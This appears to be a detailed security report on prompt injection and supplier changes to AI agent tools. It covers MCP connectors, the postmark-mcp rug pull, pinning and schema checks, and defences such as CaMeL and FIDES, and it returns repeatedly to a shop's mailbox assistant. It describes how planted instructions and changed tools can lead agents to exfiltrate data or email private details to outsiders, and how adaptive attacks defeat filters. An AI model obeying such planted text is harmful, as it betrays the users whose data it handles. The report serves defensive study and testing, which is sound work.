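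SchemaCaps's advantage over pinning is smaller than the table suggests, because every rule also produces requests for the 907 tools that suppliers added during this period. With those included, SchemaCaps produces 1,552 requests, 47% fewer than the 2,911 produced by pinning the whole definition.

Step 2 is a larger concern because a supplier, or an intruder in the supplier's systems, could put a hostile instruction in a tool's description without changing the schema. An operator who uses SchemaCaps therefore needs a separate check for descriptions. In this sample, 807 changes affected only a description or title. Asking about those too would raise the total from 645 to 1,452 and remove more than half of the saving over full pinning.

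The dangerous changes were also concentrated in a few servers. A simpler program that looked for suspicious input names flagged 84 compatible updates, 62 of which came from two servers. One of these, which automates mobile devices, added inputs for local file paths to 37 tools. None of the 84 came from MCP's official reference servers. All the servers in the sample ran locally, unlike the shop's mailbox connector. Ameur and colleagues don't present their results as a rate for MCP servers in general.

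They also replayed six real updates, including Desktop Commander's "shell" and an input that let the web-reading service Firecrawl send notifications to a chosen address. The compatibility check accepted all six, while pinning and SchemaCaps stopped them. In a separate staged attack, a script followed the planted instruction in place of a language model, so the test shows whether the rule blocks a call but not how often a real model would misuse a new input. When the researchers changed a tool's behaviour but not its schema, every rule let the attack through.

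Even comparing schemas is easy to get wrong. An earlier version of SchemaCaps accepted 27 of 330 artificial changes that widened a tool's authority without requesting approval. Ameur and colleagues fixed the two causes, and the corrected version missed none.

### What clients and administrators' settings do

These rules only help if the software that connects the model to its tools applies one of them. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products at the end of September 2026 and found none known to prompt for new approval when a tool's inputs widened.

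| Product | Evidence | Response to wider inputs |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's TypeScript and Python kits for developers | Test | Use the new definition without asking |
| Vercel AI SDK | Test | The same, unless the developer turns on a check for changes |
| VS Code | Source code | Keeps the old approval, because it belongs to the tool's name |
| Claude Code | Documentation | Refreshes the tool list and matches its rules to tool names |
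| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Documentation | Unclear |
| mcp-scan, a security scanner | Test | Gives no warning, because it compares only descriptions |

Developers who build on the first three products can add their own check. Users of a finished application, including most companies that connect ChatGPT to their files, depend on the application's settings.

Under OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, administrators can require approval for new tools but don't have to. When a supplier might later add "actions" (OpenAI's word for a connector's tools), an administrator can choose in advance to enable all of them, enable only those that read, or disable them until someone decides whether to enable them. According to an earlier version of the page, only administrators who had already selected a custom set of actions had this choice. Some apps still don't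 offer it, so their administrators can only control access to the whole app.

In ChatGPT Business, apps are on unless an administrator turns them off, while in the Enterprise and Edu versions, new apps are generally off. When OpenAI combined its actions for Google's documents, spreadsheets and slides into one Google Drive app, those actions were on by default for Business customers and off for Enterprise ones. A small company is more likely to receive a new function without deciding to, and it probably has fewer people who would notice it.

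Enabling only new read actions does not fully prevent data leaks, because a web search can still send data out. OpenAI describes the setting as applying to actions introduced later, so it may not cover an existing action that gets a new description or an additional input.

OpenAI keeps these settings separate from the permissions that the outside service grants. Approving a new OAuth scope doesn't automatically switch on an action that uses it, so a supplier's change may have to pass two checks. But disabling future actions doesn't withdraw permissions that employees have already granted.

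PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* lists three settings for each tool in Claude: always allow, needs approval and blocked. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, it lists a switch for each source and a way to release a source to a few users first. In either product, an administrator needs to know which setting a newly added tool starts with. To find out, the administrator can connect a harmless test server with one tool and approve that tool. The administrator then adds an input to the tool and a second tool to the server, and checks whether the application shows a prompt about either change.

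Advice to administrators often covers only the first approval. OpenAI's guidance for school districts lists what to check before enabling an app, including whether it can act or only read. In *AI Connectors*, Harvard's IT department (HUIT) asks staff to request a review before enabling a connector, and lists approved connectors, such as Dropbox, by name. Both precautions are sensible, but a list of names doesn't record which tools the reviewers saw in each connector. Adding the review date and the number of tools would at least let administrators see whether a connector had gained tools since its approval.

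### Rug pulls and postmark-mcp

A supplier can also change a tool to attack its users. In a rug pull, the supplier offers a harmless tool, waits for people to approve it and then makes it malicious.

Postmark is a service for sending email. In September 2025 a developer published a package called postmark-mcp on npm. It was a copy of Postmark's MCP server, which lets an assistant send mail. Koi Security, which sells software for detecting such packages, found that the first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm.

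Koi Security's account suggests that the tool had earned its users' trust over months. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, only two days later. The Hacker News (2025) also dates the malicious version to 17 September. A public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared nine days later, on 26 September.

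The amount of stolen mail is uncertain. Koi Security estimated 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day by assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in use. Paubox, an email company, reports 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm. Downloading the package doesn't mean using it to send mail, so Koi Security's estimate is little more than a guess. The developer deleted the package after Koi Security contacted him, but copies already installed kept working.

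The malicious line was in the code that sent the mail, and Koi Security reports that nothing else changed. Neither pinning the tool's definition nor SchemaCaps would have detected it. Locking the package to an approved version would have kept the update out until somebody accepted it, and a reviewer comparing the two versions would have had one new line to read. Even before the update, checking who had published the package would have shown that it wasn't Postmark.

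An operator can't lock the version of a connector that runs on the supplier's server, and the supplier may change how it behaves without meaning any harm. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* examined the 7,517 tools of all 487 connectors in Claude's directory and judged that 189 connectors probably passed some requests to another AI service, though it doesn't report having observed those requests. Zoom's tool for searching meetings, for example, may use any of ten families of models. A supplier can replace such a model without changing the tool's name, description or inputs.

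The model that uses a tool does not reliably protect against these changes. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 25 types of attack, including "configuration drift", in which a server changes its tools after the session has started. In the paper's example, the user asks the model to list the tools three times and report any difference. The server returns a harmless list twice, then one that includes dangerous tools. Configuration drift succeeded in 76.3% of trials on average, and in every trial with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1. Attacks in which a tool's behaviour changed after it had gained trust succeeded in 56.3%.

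The first figure comes from the configuration-drift test, in which another model judged whether the tested model had refused, warned the user or treated the new tools as suspicious. The judge's instructions also allowed it to count an attack as successful if the tool lists differed in a way that added dangerous abilities, which was true whenever the server worked as intended. A model that accurately reported the new tools might therefore have failed the test. The result is a reason not to rely on the model for a warning, but it doesn't measure harm and is only weak evidence of whether the model would have used the tools.

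Birhan and colleagues also tried scanning the user's request and everything the tools returned. With both scanners on, the drift attack failed in all 20 trials across four models. This result probably overstates how well the scanners work, because the instructions for one of them mentioned dangerous tools that appear in a later list. The scanners also checked each tool's official definition only once, when the server registered it, so later changes to the definition went unchecked, as they do when an administrator reviews a connector only before enabling it.

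### Pinning, signing and comparing permissions

No single method catches every kind of change.

| Method | New tool | New input | Rewritten description | Different behaviour, same definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SchemaCaps | Yes | Yes, if it widens what the tool accepts | No | No |
| Lock the version of a local package | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a reviewer finds it in the code |
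| Check the supplier's signature | No | No | No | No |
| Compare permissions | Only if it needs a new permission | Only if it needs a new permission | No | No |

Pinning is the simplest method when there are only a few connectors. A hash is enough to detect a difference, but the operator should also store the full definition so that a reviewer can see what changed. The stored copy must include any general instructions from the connector, such as Aleph's, because they are separate from the tool definitions.

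The signature row assumes that the supplier made the change. A digital signature proves that a definition came from whoever holds the signing key and that nobody has altered it since, so it helps against an intruder who tampers with the definition on its way to the operator. It would not have helped against postmark-mcp, whose developer could have signed his own malicious version. Ameur and colleagues describe ETDI, a proposal that combines signatures with a new approval request for every version. The approval request detects the supplier's own changes and creates about as much work as pinning.

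Browsers already compare permissions when an extension updates. If the update adds a permission, the browser disables the extension until the user accepts it. This produces few requests, and ignoring one is safe because the extension stays off. But PromptArmor counted 1,686 new tools and only 86 new scopes, so most new tools apparently worked within permissions that connectors already had. The shop's mailbox connector could have gained its sending function this way if employees had given it full access to the mailbox at the start. The hidden copies that postmark-mcp sent needed no new permission either, because the tool's purpose was to send email.

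Ameur and colleagues warn that even their 645 requests over 21 months "still invite rubber-stamping", and they haven't tested how users would respond. Browsers also send the request to the person trying to use the extension, which is a further weakness in a company. An employee in the middle of a task has every reason to click "accept", so the request should go to a reviewer.

An operator can reduce the number of review requests without accepting more risk. If new tools stay off until an employee asks for one, nobody has to review the rest. An operator that controls the application can keep giving the model a tool's approved description until someone has reviewed the new one. If the operator trusts the supplier, it can automatically approve changes that only narrow a tool's inputs. Such changes from an untrusted supplier should wait for review, since an attacker could combine a narrower input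 with a change in behaviour.

### The shop's mailbox connector

The shop has only one connector from an outside supplier, so its developers pin all of it by storing the text of each tool's definition and the connector's general instructions. Each time the application connects, it compares the live versions with this copy, hides any tool that isn't in the copy and gives the model only the approved descriptions. It also refuses any call with an input that the approved definition doesn't include.

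Two months later, the comparison shows that the sending tool accepts a new optional input, which attaches a file from an earlier email. All the old calls still work, and the supplier describes the input in its notice as a convenience. The sending tool was already outward, so the number of data-theft paths stays at eight. But the developers set the parser to skip attachments when the shop connected the mailbox, so the assistant has never been able to read them. The change goes into Review because the new input exposes more private data: the assistant could send customers' photographs and scanned documents to any address.

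The security lead refuses it because staff can attach files themselves. The developers don't have to switch anything off, because the application was already blocking the input.

They can't see the code on the supplier's server, so they also look for signs that the sending tool does more than the assistant asks. Each night a program compares the recipients in the shop's mail log with those in the assistant's record of its calls. An extra recipient, such as the blind-copy address in postmark-mcp, would trigger an alert the next morning. If the supplier's server copied the messages somewhere else before passing them on, the shop's log would show nothing unusual.

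## Restricting the system so that fewer changes matter

The shop now compares tool definitions at every connection, counts the contractors every week and checks its whole register every three months. An engineer could object that this work only makes up for a weak design. If the application treated all retrieved text as hostile and enforced its rules outside the model, a new source would only add more text that the rules already cover.

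Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* supports the first half of this argument by advising designers, as David C does, to plan as though an attacker could use the agent's tools. It adds that a simple mistake by the model can do the same harm. The second half of the argument depends on what information the rules require about each source.

### Marking untrusted text

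The measures that take the least effort change only the prompt. In spotlighting, the application marks or encodes untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from instructions. Another technique repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) notes that such measures generally rely on the model's learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee.

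*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested spotlighting and nine other defences against an attacker who adapts. The main tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with instructions planted in the data. The attacker learned only how often a planted text worked, then used a language model to rewrite it over six rounds for each target. PIGuard, a filter trained to recognise injections, stopped all of the benchmark's fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded.

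The user's request also affected how often the attack succeeded. With no defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to retrieved text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list, and in 43.3% of cases where the request specified everything. Spotlighting left this pattern essentially unchanged.

A more resistant model can help a great deal. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time without any defence. But an operator who relies on the model's resistance has to retest whenever the supplier replaces the model, and each new data source still gives an attacker another chance to find wording that works.

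### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses one model to plan and another to read. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern. Suppose an employee at the shop asks the assistant to summarise the last three emails about late parcels and send the summary to the warehouse manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send customers' addresses to an outsider.

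1. The planning model receives the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but not the emails. It writes a short program that reads three emails, requests a summary and sends it to the warehouse manager.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the emails in a variable that the planning model can't see.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. The planted instruction may fool this model and corrupt the summary.
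4. The interpreter tags the summary with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before sending, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tags. It might check, for instance, that the warehouse manager may read customers' emails.

The planted instruction can't add a recipient because the planning model finished the program before anyone opened the emails. But an attacker can still change the data the program uses. If the employee had asked the assistant to reply to whatever address an email gave, an attacker could have supplied a false address and received the reply. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL with checks on a plan before it runs, explains that the tags and policies exist to stop this kind of attack.

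Policies stop data injection attacks only if they are strict enough. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) planted false data instead of instructions in AgentDojo. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's separation alone and 23.1% with its normal policies. A strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, reduced this to 0%, but complete policies are much harder to write for a real system than for a benchmark.

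CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences in Ma and colleagues' tests, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. DRIFT, a design that reduced completion less, still lowered the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed when there was no attack from 70.2% to 45.6%.

One reason for this drawback is that the planning model can't revise its program after reading something unexpected. It can write branches in advance, such as one for a lost parcel and one for a late parcel. But *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that an attacker could still influence which branch runs.

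The protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, all running GPT-5.2. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database.

The first two agents' programs didn't change, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from a user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

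The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In tests of five models on their extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Even at 0.2%, an attacker who knows about the gap can target it. An operator who adds an agent therefore has to review how it receives text from the others, even if each agent is secure alone.

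### FIDES: tracking labels

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, puts two labels on each piece of data. The integrity label says whether the data is trusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both can read it:

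readers of the result = readers of the first ∩ readers of the second

The symbol ∩ means the people on both lists. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. An integrity label can also list possible writers. The summary's label would then list the possible writers of either document, so the register's writer field could supply these labels directly.

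FIDES would handle the employee's request as follows.

1. The planning model calls the email tool. Its context so far contains only trusted text.
2. FIDES finds that the emails' contents are untrusted. It stores them in variables and gives the planning model only the variables' names.
3. The planning model has an isolated model summarise the emails. FIDES stores the summary in another variable and labels it untrusted.
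4. The planning model calls the sending tool with the warehouse manager's address, which came from the employee, and the name of the summary's variable.
5. A policy engine outside the model checks the labels. It can require that the planning model chose to send in a trusted context, that every recipient may read the summary, or both. If the call passes, FIDES inserts the summary and runs the tool.

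Unlike CaMeL's planning model, the one in FIDES chooses its steps as it goes and can open a variable to read its contents. Doing so makes the model's context untrusted, so the policy engine may block later actions. FIDES can also limit what the planning model learns from a variable. For example, if the agent needs to know whether an email requests a meeting, an isolated model can read the email and answer only yes or no. An attacker can make that answer wrong but can't use it to pass on an instruction.

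In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals. The attack counts below exclude cases they thought the benchmark had scored incorrectly.

| Agent (GPT-4o, 2025) | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
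| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The completion rates are for runs without an attack. Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered some of the tasks that label checks had blocked, but an unprotected agent still completed far more. Using OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

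The zeros depend on how the researchers chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. An operator has no list of future attacks, so has to find out who can write to each field. The shop's developers had classed the delivery note as a checked field, so they would probably have labelled it trusted. FIDES would then have shown a customer's planted instruction to the planning model and allowed the actions that followed. A new source needs little further review in this design once its labels are right, but someone has to find out who can write to it first.

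Other changes can bypass the labels. FIDES and CaMeL trust tools and their descriptions, so a supplier's hostile description would reach the planning model as trusted text. FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data. If an agent emails a courier only when an order is worth more than £500, the courier learns something about the order even if the email contains no private data.

### Successors and deployments in 2026

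If every result inherits the labels of everything the model read, most of an agent's data may soon be labeled untrusted and confidential. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion". *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs actually influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the others. On AgentDojo, it removed more unnecessary labels than seven other methods, the best of which removed 38.3%, and no attack got past its integrity policy. But it kept the labels of "almost all" the attack pairs, not all of them, so it could drop a label that matters. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that existing tracking methods can also be too slow for agents that have to respond quickly.

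Prudentia, another successor, is designed to reduce the number of approvals. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues built it on top of FIDES and describe it in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). They point out that many agents already ask a person before every consequential action, and that label checks can limit these requests to actions that would break a policy.

On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an agent that asked about every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals across the tasks it completed. Label checks reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8. With o4-mini, FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and completed 75.7% of tasks, while Prudentia needed 19.2 and completed 73.2%.

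Prudentia tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that the model can avoid steps that would need approval. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This concentrates the risk in one decision, because if the user mistakenly endorses text that contains a planted instruction, the system treats that instruction as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve legitimate actions and stop attacks, but did not test this with users.

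On WASP, a benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit pages, Prudentia stopped every attack and needed no approvals. Attackers diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. The user tasks favoured Prudentia because the agent could post a comment or upvote a post without reading any untrusted text.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, a kit for developers, on 20 May 2026. Sophos, which sells security services, says in *Inside the lethal trifecta blast radius reduction in AI agent deployments* that there is no production-grade version of CaMeL. The page has no clear date, so the claim may be out of date.

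### Simpler restrictions

Most operators can't rebuild an assistant around either design, but they can use parts of the same idea.

| Restriction | Main cost | Change that still needs review |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents for reading and acting | Tasks that move between them take longer and fail more often | A new route by which one agent's text reaches another |
| Only the tools each task needs | The agent may lack a tool it needs partway through | A new tool in a task's permitted set |
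| A fixed list of outward destinations | Staff have to request new destinations | A new destination, or a new owner of an old one |
| Human approval | Interruptions | An increase in requests, or a new action whose harm is hard to see |

Granting only the tools each task needs prevents many attacks, but not all. In Costa and colleagues' 2025 test, having GPT-4o remove unneeded tools at the start reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20. An attack can still succeed if it needs only tools that the user's task also needs. Progent, which uses the user's request to set a policy on tool calls, reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points in Ma and colleagues' tests. Their adaptive attack succeeded against it 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% without a defence.

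A list of allowed destinations works even if the model follows a planted instruction, but only while every destination on it is safe. In ForcedLeak, the list included an expired domain that was not safe.

OpenAI offers a ready-made restriction on outward tools, called Lockdown Mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the mode limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* lists live browsing, agent mode, deep research, image retrieval and file downloads among the features users lose.

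Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes OpenAI acknowledging that a stored page can still contain a planted instruction. Administrators choose which apps, and which functions within them, stay available. Each app they allow may again let data leave the system, so a supplier's new function still matters in Lockdown Mode.

### A stricter rule for the shop

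Through its reviews, the shop has already closed three of its eight possible data-theft paths by disabling one or both of the tools that can send data out after the assistant reads a web page or a page that contractors can edit.

The security lead considers a single rule under which the application disables both tools whenever the context contains text written by an outsider, and keeps them disabled until the employee starts a new conversation.

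| Source in the context | Email sending now | Web fetching now | Both tools under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery notes | On | On, with approval of each address | Off |
| Support mailbox | On | On, with approval of each address | Off |
| Web pages | Off | On, with approval of each address | Off |
| Contractors' handbook pages | Off | Off | Off |

The rule would reduce the open paths from five to zero:

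open paths = outsider-written sources × outward tools still on = 4 × 0 = 0

Adding a fifth source would also leave the number of attack paths at zero (5 × 0), so the engineer's objection holds for data theft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) recommends choosing controls that together cut every attack path. Here one rule cuts all eight paths, while disconnecting the mailbox would remove only two. The register would still list all eight in case somebody turned the rule off.

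The shop added web fetching so that the assistant could look up an order and then check the parcel on the courier's site. The rule would also prevent this, because each order lookup puts a delivery note in the context. The developers could avoid the problem by using variables as FIDES does. The model would receive the order number, parcel number and products, with placeholders for everything the customer typed. The application would fill in the customer's name and address when it displayed a draft. If an employee asked about the delivery note, the application would give it to the model and disable the outward tools.

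Other drawbacks would remain. A courier's tracking page is also written by outsiders, so after reading one, the assistant couldn't fetch another in the same conversation. An employee checking 30 parcels would need 30 conversations. The assistant also couldn't send a reply based on a customer's email, a tracking page or the contractors' delivery pages, so staff would have to send these replies from the draft editor. That would leave so few uses for automatic sending that it might be better to remove the function. The application would then not depend on a correct label to prevent automatic sending.

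With the rule in place, reviewers of a new source could spend less time checking it against each outward tool, but they would still have to check that every passage gets the right label. If an employee pasted a customer's email into the assistant, the application would treat the text as the employee's own and leave both tools on. The shop could add a separate box for pasted text and label everything in it as outsider-written, but staff would have to remember to use it.

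The developers would also have to add each new outward tool to the rule, unless the rule disabled every tool except those on a short list. If the shop later let the assistant send web requests to one courier's site even after it had read outsiders' text, each of the four sources would have an open path to that site, and the number of open paths would rise from zero to four.

None of these restrictions prevents a false answer. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email can make FIDES's isolated model return an empty summary without breaking the basic policy. Even with every outward tool turned off, the shop's assistant could repeat a false refund deadline from a contractor's page, so staff still need the warning label beside the answer and have to check the refunds page.

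## Testing again after a change

The shop's developers tested the parser, the labels and the blocks on tools when they set them up, so each result describes the system as it was then. A new model version from the supplier is a good reason to test again, because the new model may follow a planted instruction that the old one ignored, or fail at a task the old one could do.

### Choosing what to rerun

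After a change, the operator tests any new attack paths, the old paths that share a source or tool with whatever changed, and the ordinary tasks that must still work. The register shows which attack paths to test.

| Change at the shop | New paths | Old paths to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors can edit the handbook | Handbook to email, handbook to web request | All six, because each ends in one of the same two tools |
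| The sending tool gains an input and the shop accepts it | None | The four that end in email |
| The developers change the mailbox parser | None | The two that begin in the mailbox |
| The supplier replaces the model | None | All eight |

Old paths need testing because changing a shared part can break a protection elsewhere. For example, a mistake in the developers' rule for the contractors' pages could have removed the block on sending email after reading a web page. Even when the selection covers every path, as in the table's first row, the developers can use most of the test runs on new paths.

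An assistant that refused every request would pass every attack test, so the shop keeps a list of 40 common tasks to check whether a restriction has gone too far. It also repeats its tests for false refund advice, which the count of data-theft paths does not include.

Some paths need only a few test runs. If the application disables a tool, a developer can submit the forbidden call directly, without going through the model, and check that the application rejects it. Paths that depend on the model's judgement need many more runs, because a model may respond differently to the same text each time.

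### Threat snapshots

To compare two versions of a system, an operator has to repeat the same attack under the same conditions. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, designed a test format for this, which they call a threat snapshot. It combines:

- a fixed agent state, including the full context the model would have at one moment
- an insertion point, where the tester adds an attack to that context
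- a scored goal, with a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the model's output matches what the attacker wanted

A tester can recreate a situation from a snapshot of the context at a single moment, without running the agent from the beginning, because the model receives everything it needs in the context each time the application calls it. In one of the paper's examples, a coding assistant reads a file of coding rules that an attacker has altered to get a malicious package into the code. Testing an attack with several steps requires a snapshot for each step.

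Bazinska and colleagues built snapshots for ten applications, each with three levels of protection, and used them to compare 34 models. They collected 194,331 different attacks through an online game. Better reasoning improved security, but larger models were not generally more secure, so an operator can't assume that moving to a larger model is safe.

A saved context can become outdated. If a supplier adds a tool, the live context includes the tool's description but the saved one doesn't. After such a change, the operator should rebuild the saved context from the live application and keep the same insertion point and goal.

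### Comparing versions of an agent

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues at NVIDIA and the security company Lakera used threat snapshots to track an agent's risk as its developers changed it (*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, 2025). The agent searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and writes a report.

To test attacks through retrieved text, the testers inserted the attack directly into the search results. If they had planted a document instead and the attack had failed, they would not have known whether the search had missed the document or the model had resisted the attack. Inserting attacks directly saves effort, but it skips the search, so an operator also needs a separate retrieval test, like the shop's 20 common questions.

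The researchers tested 22 snapshots with 21 attacks each and ran each attack five times, for 2,310 runs in total. They scored each run after each of three stages of the agent's work. For attacks in retrieved text, the average score fell from 0.38 at the first summary to 0.17 in the final report. Even so, at least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 snapshots.

Ghosh and colleagues then told the final stage to leave out links and text unrelated to the report's topic, and retested a few snapshots in which the agent had been consistently vulnerable. The average score fell by about half, but in every snapshot at least one attack still succeeded completely. A team that tracked only the average would have recorded a large improvement even though an attacker could still achieve every goal. The researchers left to future work whether the new instruction made the reports less useful.

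Small differences between versions should also be interpreted cautiously, because another model did much of the scoring. In a sample of 99 reports, that model's score exactly matched a person's 76.8% of the time. The snapshots did not cover tool misuse, so they are better evidence about false or unwanted text in reports than about planted instructions that trigger an action.

### Finding attack paths automatically

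A snapshot tests a path that somebody has already identified. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that also searches for paths.

1. An Analyzer agent reads the target's code and configuration. It traces data that an attacker could control to sensitive operations, such as changing a file or running a command, and records the evidence for each possible path.
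2. An Exploiter agent tries those paths on an isolated copy of the system. It may use only the access a real attacker would have, and it revises attacks that fail.
3. A separate program checks whether the harm occurred, so neither agent can declare its own success.

One test case was AutoGPT, an open-source agent that could copy code from any secure web address the model supplied. It added the user's GitHub credentials to the request, so anyone who could influence the address could receive them. The Analyzer reported this connection between the address and the credentials. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent the researchers used for comparison, opened the relevant file but did not report it.

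Liang and colleagues tested AgentXploit on 72 known vulnerabilities in 12 open-source projects. Averaged over three runs, it found and exploited 59.3% of them, compared with 38.4% for Codex using the same underlying model. With a matching token budget, Codex reached 46.3%. In the run they examined in detail, 20 of AgentXploit's 29 failures happened because the Analyzer had not found the path. False alarms also take time to check. When the researchers reviewed all five possible paths reported for one project, two were wrong.

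AgentXploit missed about 40% of known vulnerabilities, so an operator can't treat a clean report as proof of safety. An Analyzer that read only the code would also miss the contractors' arrival at the shop. An operator could give the Analyzer the register as well, but these results don't show how much that would help.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an attack has the same probability p of succeeding on every run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a success is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that probability is 5%:

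(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 clean runs, the bound is about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a good approximation.

An attacker may be able to try more than once. The chance of at least one success in k independent tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At 3% per try, 50 tries give 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound per try | Chance of a success in 50 tries at that rate |
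|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The last column gives the highest rate that the test has not ruled out. The true rate may be far lower.

The bound applies only to what the runs sampled. If the shop divided 96 clean runs equally among its eight paths, each path would have only 12 runs and an upper bound of about 22%. Repeating one planted email 100 times would test that email but give little evidence about other wordings. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a larger set of attacks may likewise contain the same attack repeated many times.

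Published results also show that attempts are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have risen to about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. A likely explanation is that attacks almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. An average success rate would therefore overstate the danger on some paths and understate it on others.

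### Attackers who adapt

The calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, but an attacker can study a defence and design a new attack against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. The attacks came from programs that used the result of each attempt to improve the next, and from a competition with more than 500 people.

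The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most defences had reported rates near zero. Two of the defences, spotlighting and repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. An operator who had run only the fixed attacks could have correctly calculated a low upper bound on the success rate and still badly underestimated the danger.

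Later work supports this. Ma and colleagues' rewritten attacks got past a filter that had stopped every fixed attack. In Liang and colleagues' tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, the Exploiter's success rate rose from 48.0% with its initial attacks to 79.2% after 50 rounds of revision. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained because its latest models had reached the top of commonly used robustness tests.

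Adaptive tests can also be harsher than real conditions. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. A stranger who emails the shop can't see the assistant's context or score each attempt, but a customer who receives replies gets some feedback, and an insider gets more. The shop should therefore have someone rewrite failed attacks over several rounds instead of only replaying old ones.

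### Current results

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives separate results for several kinds of work. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking. The safeguards in the first two rows are probes, which inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test used "auto mode", which adds a check that can block dangerous tool calls.

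| Work | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios breached, model alone | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
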